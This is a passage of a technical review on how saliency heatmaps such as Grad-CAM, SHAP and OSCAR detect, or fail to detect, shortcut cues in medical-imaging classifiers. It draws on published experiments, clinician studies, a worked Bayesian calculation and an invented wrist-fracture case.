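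The table gives the results for plain gradients and the hospital tag. Each number is the structural similarity (SSIM) between two maps, where 1 means identical. The ideal map marks only the tag.

| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Normal network on tagged images, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
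| Faulty against normal network, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

When the tag was in the image, the faulty networks' maps marked it. But the normal networks' maps resembled the ideal map almost as closely, and slightly more closely on the dog photographs, even though adding the tag hardly ever changed those networks' answers. A tag that was bright in the map was therefore poor evidence that the network relied on it. Some of the similarity to the ideal map may come from SSIM, since the ideal map is blank nearly everywhere and a gradient map is faint over much of the image.

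Adebayo and colleagues use the comparison on untagged images to argue that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown cue. Their results support this claim less well than they suggest. By their rule of thumb, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, so for three of the four methods the faulty network's maps looked rather different from the normal network's. Only guided backpropagation gave similar maps, with an SSIM of 0.64 to 0.75.

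The conclusion still holds in practice, because someone judging a single network has no normal version of it for comparison. There is also no figure for how much the maps of two normal networks trained from different random starts differ, and they might differ just as much.

A network's reliance on the blurred background was harder to detect. No method showed it reliably, even when the blur was in the image and the researchers knew what to look for.

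Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test that did include Grad-CAM. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. They added a mark to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images and to none of the negative ones. The mark was a hospital tag in the lower left corner, a set of bright vertical lines or a slanting cover over the lower part of the image.

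The test images had marks in the same proportion, so the network's AUC rose with the contamination and was almost 1 when every positive image had a mark. Choosing a network by its performance alone would therefore have meant choosing the worst one.

Sun and colleagues evaluated the maps on up to 100 images whose predicted class changed when they added or removed the mark. Their main measure was the share of the mark's pixels that fell among the hottest 10% of the map. As a second measure, they compared the maps with and without the mark, which should differ if the prediction does.

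The two methods that came closest to the ideal were SHAP, which hides groups of pixels in many combinations and divides the effect on the output among them, and Attri-Net, a classifier designed to produce its own explanations. The gradient-based methods, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, did poorly. Guided backpropagation marked the added pixels about equally whether or not the network relied on them. Only Attri-Net's maps showed the vertical lines in a form that a person could recognise.

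The main measure penalizes coarse maps. On a 7×7 grid, a line from top to bottom passes through a column of seven cells. If Grad-CAM marks exactly that column, the hottest 10% of pixels after bilinear interpolation form a strip 0.7 cells wide down the middle of the column. A thin line inside the strip scores 1 and a line near the column's edge scores 0, although the 7×7 map is equally accurate in both cases. Some of Grad-CAM's poor result may therefore come from the enlargement, but that doesn't help a user who sees only the enlarged map.

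Attri-Net's maps show what the model relies on as well as where it is in the image. The model generates a map for each disease that shows how the image would have to change to belong to the opposite class, and a simple logistic regression turns these maps into a prediction. A later paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), describes a version trained on X-rays with the text "CXR-ROOM1" added to images of enlarged hearts. The text was legible in the model's overall picture of that disease, so a reader could identify the cue. But the method explains only Attri-Net's own predictions and can't explain a ResNet that a hospital already uses.

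### Comparing maps over a whole dataset

Delzer and Bender contrast local explanations, which concern a single decision, with global ones, which describe a model's behaviour in general. A CAM is local, but Achara and colleagues combine many CAMs in OSCAR, a procedure for checking whether a network relies on a particular attribute, such as the patient's sex.

OSCAR compares the network under test with two others. A baseline network learns the same task from data in which the attribute is balanced across the labels, and an attribute network learns to predict the attribute. OSCAR divides each test image into regions and ranks them by average heat, using Grad-CAM by default. It then takes each region's median rank over all images, which gives one ranking per network.

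If the tested network uses the attribute, its ranking should resemble the attribute network's. But two networks may agree simply because both ignore the edges of the picture. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes the agreement that the baseline can account for. Write $T$ for the tested network, $A$ for the attribute network and $B$ for the baseline:

$$\rho_{TA\cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{TA} - \rho_{TB}\,\rho_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{TB}^2)(1-\rho_{AB}^2)}}$$

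Suppose the tested network's ranking correlates at 0.6 with the attribute network's, and the attribute network's correlates at 0.75 with the baseline's. If the tested network's ranking also correlates at 0.8 with the baseline's, the numerator of the partial correlation is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, so there is no evidence of a shortcut. If it correlates at only 0.2 with the baseline's, the partial correlation is about 0.69.

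Achara and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces in which hair colour went with gender in 9,950 of 10,000 images, and on chest X-rays in which fluid around the lungs went with sex in the same proportion. They also used brain scans with a similar imbalance between Alzheimer's disease and sex. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans.

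To test whether the procedure gave such values for every network, the researchers added more images that broke the pattern. As the share of these images in the training set rose to 40%, the partial correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and became negative for faces. Accuracy also rose in the group the network classified least accurately.

On X-rays, a simple classifier predicted sex from the networks' internal features with an AUC of 0.924 for a heavily biased ResNet-50 and 0.909 for the balanced one. The two networks contained almost the same information about sex, even though only the first showed strong signs of relying on it.

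In a further experiment, the researchers intervened just before the network's final pooling step, turning down the regions that OSCAR linked to the attribute and turning up those it linked to the task. On faces, this raised the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%. Shuffling the regions left it at 21.1% on average, so the gain depended on which regions were adjusted.

On X-rays the same adjustment did little, raising the worst group's accuracy from 25.9% to 30.3% in the ResNet-50 and lowering it from 34.6% to 33.4% in an Inception network. Achara and colleagues suspect that the sex-related cue in X-rays is diffuse, perhaps because breast tissue casts a shadow over much of the image. They also note that fluid doesn't always collect in the same place, which makes it hard to choose which regions to amplify.

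OSCAR is a good test only for shortcuts the user already suspects. The user must name the attribute, have labels for it and train two more networks. The images must also be aligned so that a region covers roughly the same anatomy in each. A shortcut that affects only a small subgroup can fail to show up in the median.

### Editing the X-ray instead

A network might learn to report pneumonia whenever anything is wrong with the lungs. On an X-ray with a tumour, the network's heatmap for "pneumonia" would mark the tumour. The map would look convincing because the marked area would lie inside the lung, where a doctor expects pneumonia.

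One can find this fault by adding a tumour to a healthy X-ray and checking whether the prediction for pneumonia changes. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built an image generator for this purpose in *RoentMod*. The user supplies a real X-ray and names a finding, which the generator is designed to add without changing the rest of the anatomy.

Cooke and colleagues tested four existing models on X-rays without findings and on edited copies. In all four, adding one finding changed the predictions for the others. Adding other findings raised ElixrB's predictions for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs by 58 to 75 percentile points. Even in Ark+, the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for other conditions by 20 to 58 points.

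These numbers depend on the quality of the edited images. A radiologist and a radiology resident each judged 400 of them, and rated 93% of the 800 as realistic. For six of the eight findings, the requested abnormality was present in 89% to 99% of cases, and the researchers dropped the other two findings from the later tests. The readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, which Cooke and colleagues acknowledge may have made the results look better.

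The generator also tended to enlarge the heart. Depending on the request, 35% to 50% of images showed an unrequested enlarged heart, rising to 92% when the request was for fluid in the lungs. A model that predicted an enlarged heart was therefore often right. The enlarged hearts can't explain why the prediction for a hernia rose too, but an invisible trace of the generator might. Both large general-purpose models, ElixrB and Ark+, tended to predict fluid in the lungs whatever the edit had added. Passing a healthy X-ray through the generator without adding a finding would help separate the effect of the finding from that of the editing.

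Cooke and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of real and edited images. It lost most of the suspected shortcuts, but it now tended to underestimate one finding when another was present. Its AUC improved by 3% to 19% on held-out images from its own source and from a second hospital dataset. The improvement supports their diagnosis, since removing a harmless quirk would probably not help so much, but the extra training images may also have helped in other ways.

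### Heatmaps against radiologists' outlines

Many medical studies compare heatmaps with outlines drawn by specialists. The overlap shows how often a reader would find the heat on the disease, but it doesn't test whether the heatmap is faithful to the model. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight methods, including Grad-CAM, on X-rays with outlined collapsed lungs or boxes around pneumonia.

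They treated the heat at each pixel as a prediction that the pixel lay inside the outline. Precision is the share of marked pixels that are inside, and recall is the share of the outlined area that the map marks. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, and a perfect map scores 1.

As a control, Arun and colleagues averaged all the outlines in the training and validation data and used the result as the "heatmap" for every patient.

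| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of the eight methods | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best of the eight methods (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on outlines or boxes | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, beat the average outline. Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the average outline on collapsed lungs and did worse on pneumonia. The average outline contains no information about the classifier or the patient, so heat in roughly the right part of the chest is weak evidence that the network has found the disease.

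XRAI placed its heat best, but it was among the methods that depended least on what the network had learned. In the randomisation test, XRAI's maps stayed more similar to the originals than its maps of two different patients were to each other. Grad-CAM passed the test on both datasets.

Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta led a larger comparison, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. Two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten findings in chest X-rays, and three others drew a second set as a human benchmark for the heatmaps.

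Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference averaged about a quarter lower than the radiologists'. The gap was widest for small or irregular findings. But on two findings, Grad-CAM matched the reference better than the second group of radiologists did, so the human standard was also imperfect.

The results for pacemakers, tubes and other devices show why a miss is hard to interpret. The model recognised them very well, with an AUC of about 0.97, but the hottest point of the map fell on the device in only about 36% of cases. The map may be at fault, because its coarse grid may have put the peak beside a thin wire. The fault may also lie in the model, which may have relied on something that accompanies devices, such as the way technicians position very ill patients. Erasing the device from the picture and running the model again would help to show which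 explanation is right.

When a heatmap highlights the wrong region, researchers still tend to blame the model. In *Beyond Classification*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a vision transformer that classified breast ultrasound images reliably. They scored each patch by how similar its token was to the token that feeds the classifier, and the highest scores often lay outside the lesion. They concluded that the model relied heavily on background shortcuts.

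To check for a fault in their method, they compared the transformer with a ResNet-50, whose top regions tended to overlap the lesion. This comparison doesn't rule one out, because a transformer can copy information about the lesion into background tokens, as the work on registers suggests, and a convolutional network has no comparable mechanism. Similarity between two tokens also doesn't measure how much one contributed to the other. The shortcut may be real, but covering the background would be a better test of it.

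### What people do with the maps

A map can show evidence of a fault without anyone acting on it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), an earlier study with the same first author as the planted-tag experiments, placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The maps clearly marked the backgrounds, with SSIM scores of 0.78 to 0.98 against a map of the background alone. Yet users did not convincingly reject the faulty model, although they did reject models with other kinds of faults. Perhaps a sky behind a bird looks too natural to raise suspicion.

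Adebayo and colleagues followed this up in 2022 with a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants looked at a network that classifies dog breeds and rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some of them about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings for the faulty network.

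| Explanation | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how strongly a concept that the user names, such as a hospital tag, affects the output. It was the only method that led people to reject the network, and it did so only after they were warned. The heatmaps lowered the median answer from "probably yes" to neutral, whether or not people were warned, but a neutral answer falls well short of recognizing that the model is faulty.

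*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence about clinicians. In this randomised survey, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, such as one that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw heatmaps that explained the predictions.

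Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and biased predictions with heatmaps lowered it by 9.1 points. The difference of about 2 points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Heatmaps may therefore have helped modestly, but they are unlikely to have undone most of the harm.

Age is hard to spot in a heatmap because signs of it are spread over the bones and soft tissue of the whole chest. A printed tag might have been easier to notice, but age-related biases are probably more common in hospitals than biases caused by a large, obvious label.

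Heatmaps seem to help when the model is good. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, published in 2026, reports a test in which three radiologists read 912 CT images first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they needed about 25% less time. Because they all read the images in that order, some of the gain may come from having seen them before. The heatmap's hottest point fell on the lesion in 91% of cases, so the radiologists had little chance to show whether they would notice a faulty model.

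A stable heatmap also doesn't mean that the prediction is still sound. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays so that the AUC of a commercial prototype fell by 8.6% while its heatmaps stayed the same. Experts who tried to pick out the altered images were right less than 44.8% of the time. The alterations were deliberate, so the results don't show how often predictions get worse by accident while the heatmaps stay the same.

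### Where maps have helped

Heatmaps have revealed faults that did not show up in accuracy figures. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) compares two networks for recognising melanoma, a skin cancer, that both had an AUC of 85% on the same data. Grad-CAM and SHAP maps suggested that the second network gave weight to the dark corners of the photographs.

*Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) counts the COVID-19 work of DeGrave and colleagues as another success. In that work, too, the maps highlighted areas outside the lungs, and the marker swap confirmed the suspicion.

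The cues in these two cases were visible, took up a small part of the image, and lay where a doctor could see at once that no sign of the disease belonged. They were also present in the images that people examined. This pattern fits the advice of Adebayo and colleagues, who recommend confirming a suspicion by making a heatmap of an image that contains the suspected cue, for the class that the cue goes with.

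Suppose a network has learned to treat a ruler in a photograph as a sign of melanoma. A researcher who looks only at maps of harmless moles without rulers will not discover this, however many she examines. If she adds a ruler to one of those photographs and maps the score for "melanoma", the map could reveal the fault. Checking whether the ruler raises the score is a better test than the map, because it measures the ruler's effect directly.

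Routine inspection of heatmaps can identify cases worth testing for reliance on artefacts. *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 paper on a network for chest X-rays, reports that clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps and gave them an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. In 9% of the maps, they also noted heat on visible artefacts, such as objects or marks in the image. All 100 maps came from correctly classified X-rays, so these cases would have counted as successes in any table of results. Erasing the artefacts would show which correct classifications depended on them.

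*Deep neural network or dermatologist?* proposes that heat on a clinically irrelevant area could be a signal to ignore that prediction, but that heat on the lesion should not count as proof that the network has learned anything medically meaningful. The warning about heat on the lesion is sound. Ignoring predictions because of heat elsewhere needs some caution, because Adebayo and colleagues found that maps also marked tags the network did not use, so a doctor who always did this would sometimes discard a good prediction.

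## How to weigh a puzzling heatmap in a model diagnosis

Heat on the background is evidence of a fault only if it appears more often in faulty models than in sound ones. If it is equally common in both, it doesn't make a fault more likely, however strange the map looks.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a team believes, before seeing any heatmap, that its classifier has a 30% chance of relying on a shortcut. Suppose also that strong background heat appears in the maps of 70% of models with a shortcut and 35% of models without one. Of 1,000 such models, 300 have a shortcut, and 210 of those show background heat. Of the 700 models without a shortcut, 245 also show it. So 210 of the 455 models with background heat, or about 46%, have a shortcut.

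The calculation is shorter with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. New evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the evidence appears with a shortcut than without one. Here the ratio is 0.70/0.35, or 2:

$$\frac{0.30}{0.70} \times \frac{0.70}{0.35} \approx 0.86, \qquad \frac{0.86}{1 + 0.86} \approx 0.46$$

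The team then swaps the background for one from another class, and the prediction changes. If this happens with 80% of shortcut models and 10% of sound ones, the likelihood ratio is 8. The odds rise to about 6.9 and the probability to 0.87.

| Evidence (all numbers invented) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.30 |
| Background heat | 2 | 0.46 |
| Background heat, and the swap changes the prediction | 2 × 8 | 0.87 |
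| Background heat, but the swap changes nothing | 2 × 0.22 | 0.16 |
| No background heat | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Background heat that is equally common in both kinds of model | 1 | 0.30 |
| The same equally common heat, and the swap changes the prediction | 1 × 8 | 0.77 |

The swap changes the probability much more than the heatmap does, and it is still useful when the heatmap is worthless. Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the heatmap and the swap result are independent among shortcut models and among sound ones. This is only roughly true, but it is more reasonable for a heatmap and a swap than for two heatmaps.

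Measured rates for real models are hard to find, so a team has to guess how often sound models and shortcut models show the heat, and should try several values. The likelihood ratio is at most one divided by the rate in sound models, which it would reach only if every shortcut model showed the heat.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, cites a mammogram study in which the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the lesion only 41% of the time. If the hottest point misses the lesion 59% of the time even in sound models, a miss can be at most 1.7 times as likely in a model that relies on a shortcut. A miss would then raise a 30% suspicion of a shortcut to no more than 42%. Some of the misses in that study may have come from shortcuts, in which case the miss rate for sound models is lower and a miss could raise the suspicion further.

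### Why twenty maps are not twenty pieces of evidence

If a team finds background heat in all twenty maps from a model, the heat probably has the same cause in each, because the maps share the same weights, padding and code. Doubling the odds of a shortcut for each map, as if they were independent evidence, would multiply the odds by about a million and make a shortcut seem certain.

Suppose padding causes the heat in 35% of sound models, and does so on every image. A sound model then has the same 35% chance of producing twenty hot maps as of producing one hot map from a single image. If the shortcut models are equally consistent, the likelihood ratio is still 2 and the probability is still 46%. In practice, maps vary between images, so the other nineteen add some evidence, but much less than nineteen independent tests would.

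Drawing more maps shows how often this model produces the heat. Achara and colleagues resampled their test images 10,000 times to calculate confidence intervals for their combined maps. These intervals cover the variation between images, so they can be very narrow even if the pattern comes from padding.

### The checks in order of cost

Checking the code and layer takes minutes. The team confirms that the map uses the intended layer, class and crop and, where the network allows it, compares the sum of the map's cells with the class score. If the team finds a mistake, it should redraw the map before going further.

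A puzzling heatmap should be compared with one from a method that works differently. Innani and colleagues recommend reporting at least one method based on gradients and one based on changing the image, and describing where they disagree. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, small differences are normal, but a large one, such as when one map marks a lung mass and another marks the edge of the picture, needs investigation. The review warns against choosing a map because it matches clinical intuition, since the explanation is meant to check the model.

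A blank image reveals patterns the network produces without any content. *Hierarchical Multimodal Fusion of Multi-Sequence MRI and Clinical Metadata*, a study of shoulder scans, instead hides such patterns by masking out any heat on the zero-padded background and the air around the body. This makes the pictures tidier but could also hide a real fault. For example, if one hospital's scans needed wider padding, a network might recognise the hospital by the width of the border. The study does treat its maps only as qualitative checks and bases its findings on test results for patients.

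Averaging maps over a random sample of images avoids the bias of hand-picked ones, but the sample has to be large enough. If a cue occurs in 5% of images, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of missing it entirely, and it takes 59 images to have a 95% chance of including it.

Averaging heatmaps can also hide a rare cue. Delzer and Bender describe an alternative called SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps into clusters. In a set of handwritten digits where half of the zeros were red, the heatmaps of the zeros formed two clusters, one for zeros that the network recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape. But they found that SpRAy worked poorly with complex cues and with very small groups.

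Averaging heatmaps pixel by pixel makes little sense if objects appear in different places in different images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) instead divides each image into meaningful segments and records the mean heat in each, so one can compare the heat on rulers or patches of sky across images.

Training and held-out performance have usually been measured already. A large gap between them suggests memorisation, though a small one doesn't rule out a shortcut. The comparison is only fair if no patient appears in both sets. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, ask authors to report the level at which they separated the data and whether performance was consistent between training and internal test data.

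To test a model on images in which the suspected cue and the label don't go together, someone has to record which images contain the cue. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a cue that often matched the type of clothing. The cue was a coloured square in the corner, the kind of background or a tint over the whole image. As the cue matched the clothing more often in training, accuracy rose on test images where it matched equally often and fell on test images with randomly assigned cues.

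Real datasets may contain too few images that break the pattern. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) points out that directly changing the suspected cue removes the need for an unbiased test set. Its method uses an image generator, which requires strong assumptions that can't be tested with ordinary data.

The team swaps or removes the suspected region and, separately, a control region of the same size and shape at a similar distance from the edge. Only the difference between the two effects counts as evidence, because any edit can disturb a network. For tissue images, Innani and colleagues suggest blurring the region or filling it with neighbouring tissue.

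Dembinsky and colleagues go further and show the network only the object or only the cue. They subtract its accuracy on the cue from its accuracy on the object, so a negative value means the network predicts better from the cue. This requires images where the object and the cue can be cleanly separated.

Retraining the model without the cue takes the most resources of any check, but it also produces a possible replacement. The team should judge the new model by its performance on the groups, not by its heatmaps. Dembinsky and colleagues tested training methods that penalise heat outside the object or align the heat with it. These methods raised the share of heat on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images with random cues by at most 1.6 points.

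Training on images that showed only the object improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points. It worked best for cues that can be cut away, such as the corner square, and less well for the tint. Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's settings by accuracy on the same random-cue images, so even these gains are probably overestimated.

### What each explanation predicts

The table lists typical results for the five explanations of background heat.

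| Explanation | Code and layer | Second method; blank image | Average of random maps | Training against held-out | Groups where cue and label part | Swap against control | Retraining without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised images | No fault | Covering the region matters on some training images; blank map has no matching pattern | No steady hot spot | Large gap | No consistent drop | Larger effect on particular training images only | Gap remains |
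| Shortcut | No fault | Covering the region matters; blank map has no matching pattern | Heat follows the cue | Small gap | Clear drop | Larger effect than control | Better where cue and label part |
| Informative context | No fault | Covering the region matters; blank map has no matching pattern | Heat follows the context | Small gap | Clear drop, but such cases are rare in use | Larger effect than control | Worse in use |
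| Artefact of the method | No fault | Covering the region has little effect; blank map may show the pattern | Often a fixed pattern | Not informative | No drop | Same as control | No change in performance |
| Coding error | Fault found | Methods disagree, unless both use the faulty code | Heat often shifted or on the wrong class | Not informative | No drop | Same as control | No change in performance |

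A shortcut and informative context give nearly identical results because the network does the same thing in both cases. They differ in whether the cue will still occur with the label where people use the model, and no test on the existing images can establish that.

A model can also have several of these problems at once. Covering or swapping any single region may not reveal a shortcut that spans the whole image, such as a tint.

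### An invented wrist-fracture classifier

In this invented example, a hospital has trained a ResNet-50 to report fractures on wrist X-rays. A radiologist notices that the Grad-CAM map for one correctly reported fracture is hottest in the lower left corner, far from the bones. X-rays from the emergency department have a printed letter E near that corner, and most of the hospital's fractures come from that department.

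The developer checks the code and finds that the program crops the X-ray before classifying it but draws the map over the uncropped picture. After she corrects this, the hot spot moves inwards and lands on the letter, so the bug had misplaced the heat but not caused it.

On a blank image, the map before rescaling has a frame about a twentieth as strong as the hot spot, so padding is an unlikely cause. She then covers one patch of the X-ray at a time with nearby texture. Covering the wrist lowers the fracture score most and covering the letter second most, while Grad-CAM ranks the letter first. Both methods still suggest that the letter matters.

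She draws maps for 200 randomly chosen held-out X-rays, all on the same colour scale. Strong heat appears in the corner of 62 of the 80 X-rays with a letter and 3 of the 120 without one. Accuracy is 97% on the training images and 94.7% on held-out images from other patients, so there is probably little harmful memorisation.

Next, she divides the 1,500 held-out X-rays into four groups. The last column gives results for a network she later trains without the letter.

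| Held-out X-rays | Number | Original network correct | Retrained network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, fracture | 540 | 529 (98%) | 510 (94%) |
| Letter, no fracture | 60 | 45 (75%) | 52 (87%) |
| No letter, fracture | 210 | 178 (85%) | 190 (90%) |
| No letter, no fracture | 690 | 669 (97%) | 663 (96%) |
| All | 1,500 | 1,421 (94.7%) | 1,415 (94.3%) |

The original network does worst in the two groups where the letter doesn't match its usual diagnosis. A shortcut would produce this pattern, but so would images that are harder to classify in those groups. Emergency patients without a fracture may have swollen wrists or old injuries, and fractures from other departments may have partly healed. The 75% figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%.

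The swap test helps here because it changes the letter but not the wrist. The developer takes 200 correctly classified X-rays that have neither a letter nor a fracture. Pasting in the letter and its surroundings from emergency X-rays changes 30 predictions to "fracture". Pasting in a patch of the same size from the opposite corner of those emergency X-rays changes 4. The letter therefore affects the output, although it usually isn't enough to change the prediction by itself.

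A network that relies on the letter is more likely to miss fractures in patients from elsewhere. The letter is arguably informative context, since emergency patients at this hospital have more fractures, but the radiologist already knows which department sent the patient.

The developer covers the letter's area in every X-ray, with or without a letter, in both training and testing. If she covered only the letters, the cover would become the new cue. She retrains the network five times and keeps the run with the middle overall accuracy. The retrained network finds 12 more of the fractures in X-rays without a letter and raises fewer false alarms in the emergency department. Its overall accuracy is slightly lower, so she would have chosen the original if she had compared only that figure.

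The retrained network is still wrong about 8 of the 60 emergency X-rays without a fracture (13%), compared with 4% of the fracture-free X-rays from other departments, and the reason is unclear. These wrists may be harder to read, or the network may recognise the emergency department's machine by its contrast. Testing the network on X-rays of uninjured wrists taken on that machine could settle this. Another heatmap would not, and neither would swapping one region, because the contrast extends over the whole image.

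The hospital withdraws the original network and runs the retrained one for three months without showing doctors its results. During those months, the hospital also collects the missing X-rays. If the retrained network reports fractures in many uninjured wrists from the emergency machine, the developer will look for more training images that don't follow the usual pairing of machine and diagnosis.

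### What a report can claim

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The map was hot over the letter in 62 of 80 randomly chosen X-rays that had one | The heatmaps |
| These cells contributed most to the class score | The heatmap, if the method is exact for that network and layer |
| The letter affects the network's output | A swap or removal, with a control region |
| The network has overfitted | Training and held-out performance |
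| The network recognises fractures by the break in the bone | Edits that add or remove only the break |
| The network works at other hospitals | New data from those hospitals |
| The heatmaps help doctors | A study of doctors with and without them |

*Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification*, a review of colorectal cancer research, warns against treating plausible maps as biological validation, causal evidence or proof of clinical usefulness. It advises researchers to decide in advance who will use an explanation and for what decision. Innani and colleagues think an intervention is needed before anyone claims that a highlighted region drives the output.

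Under the CLAIM checklist, authors who use an explanation method should give its parameters and describe how they validated it in that study. They should also test the model on external data, or justify not doing so, and analyze incorrect results. Analyzing incorrect results is useful when a paper would otherwise show heatmaps only from correctly classified images.

Few studies meet this standard. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a review of 490 radiology studies published from 2016 to early 2021. Of these, 179 used explanation methods, but only one formally measured the quality of its explanations. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues reviewed 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024. Among the 193 that validated their explanations, 104 relied on experts or users and 10 on quantitative measures alone. Another 74 combined several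 kinds of validation, so more than those 10 used quantitative measures.

How much evidence a report needs depends on the risk. Innani and colleagues suggest that pictures may be enough for low-risk uses such as pre-screening slides. For moderate-risk uses, they would require numerical tests of faithfulness, and for high-risk uses, several methods plus tests at different sites. They also cite a panel of 37 cancer experts that considered performance and generalisability essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability only recommended.

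For the wrist classifier, a fair summary would be that adding the letter changed 15% of predictions, compared with 2% for a control patch, and that retraining without the letter improved accuracy in both groups where the letter did not match the diagnosis. The report should add that the cause of the remaining false alarms in the emergency department is unknown. It could include the original heatmap to show what prompted the investigation.
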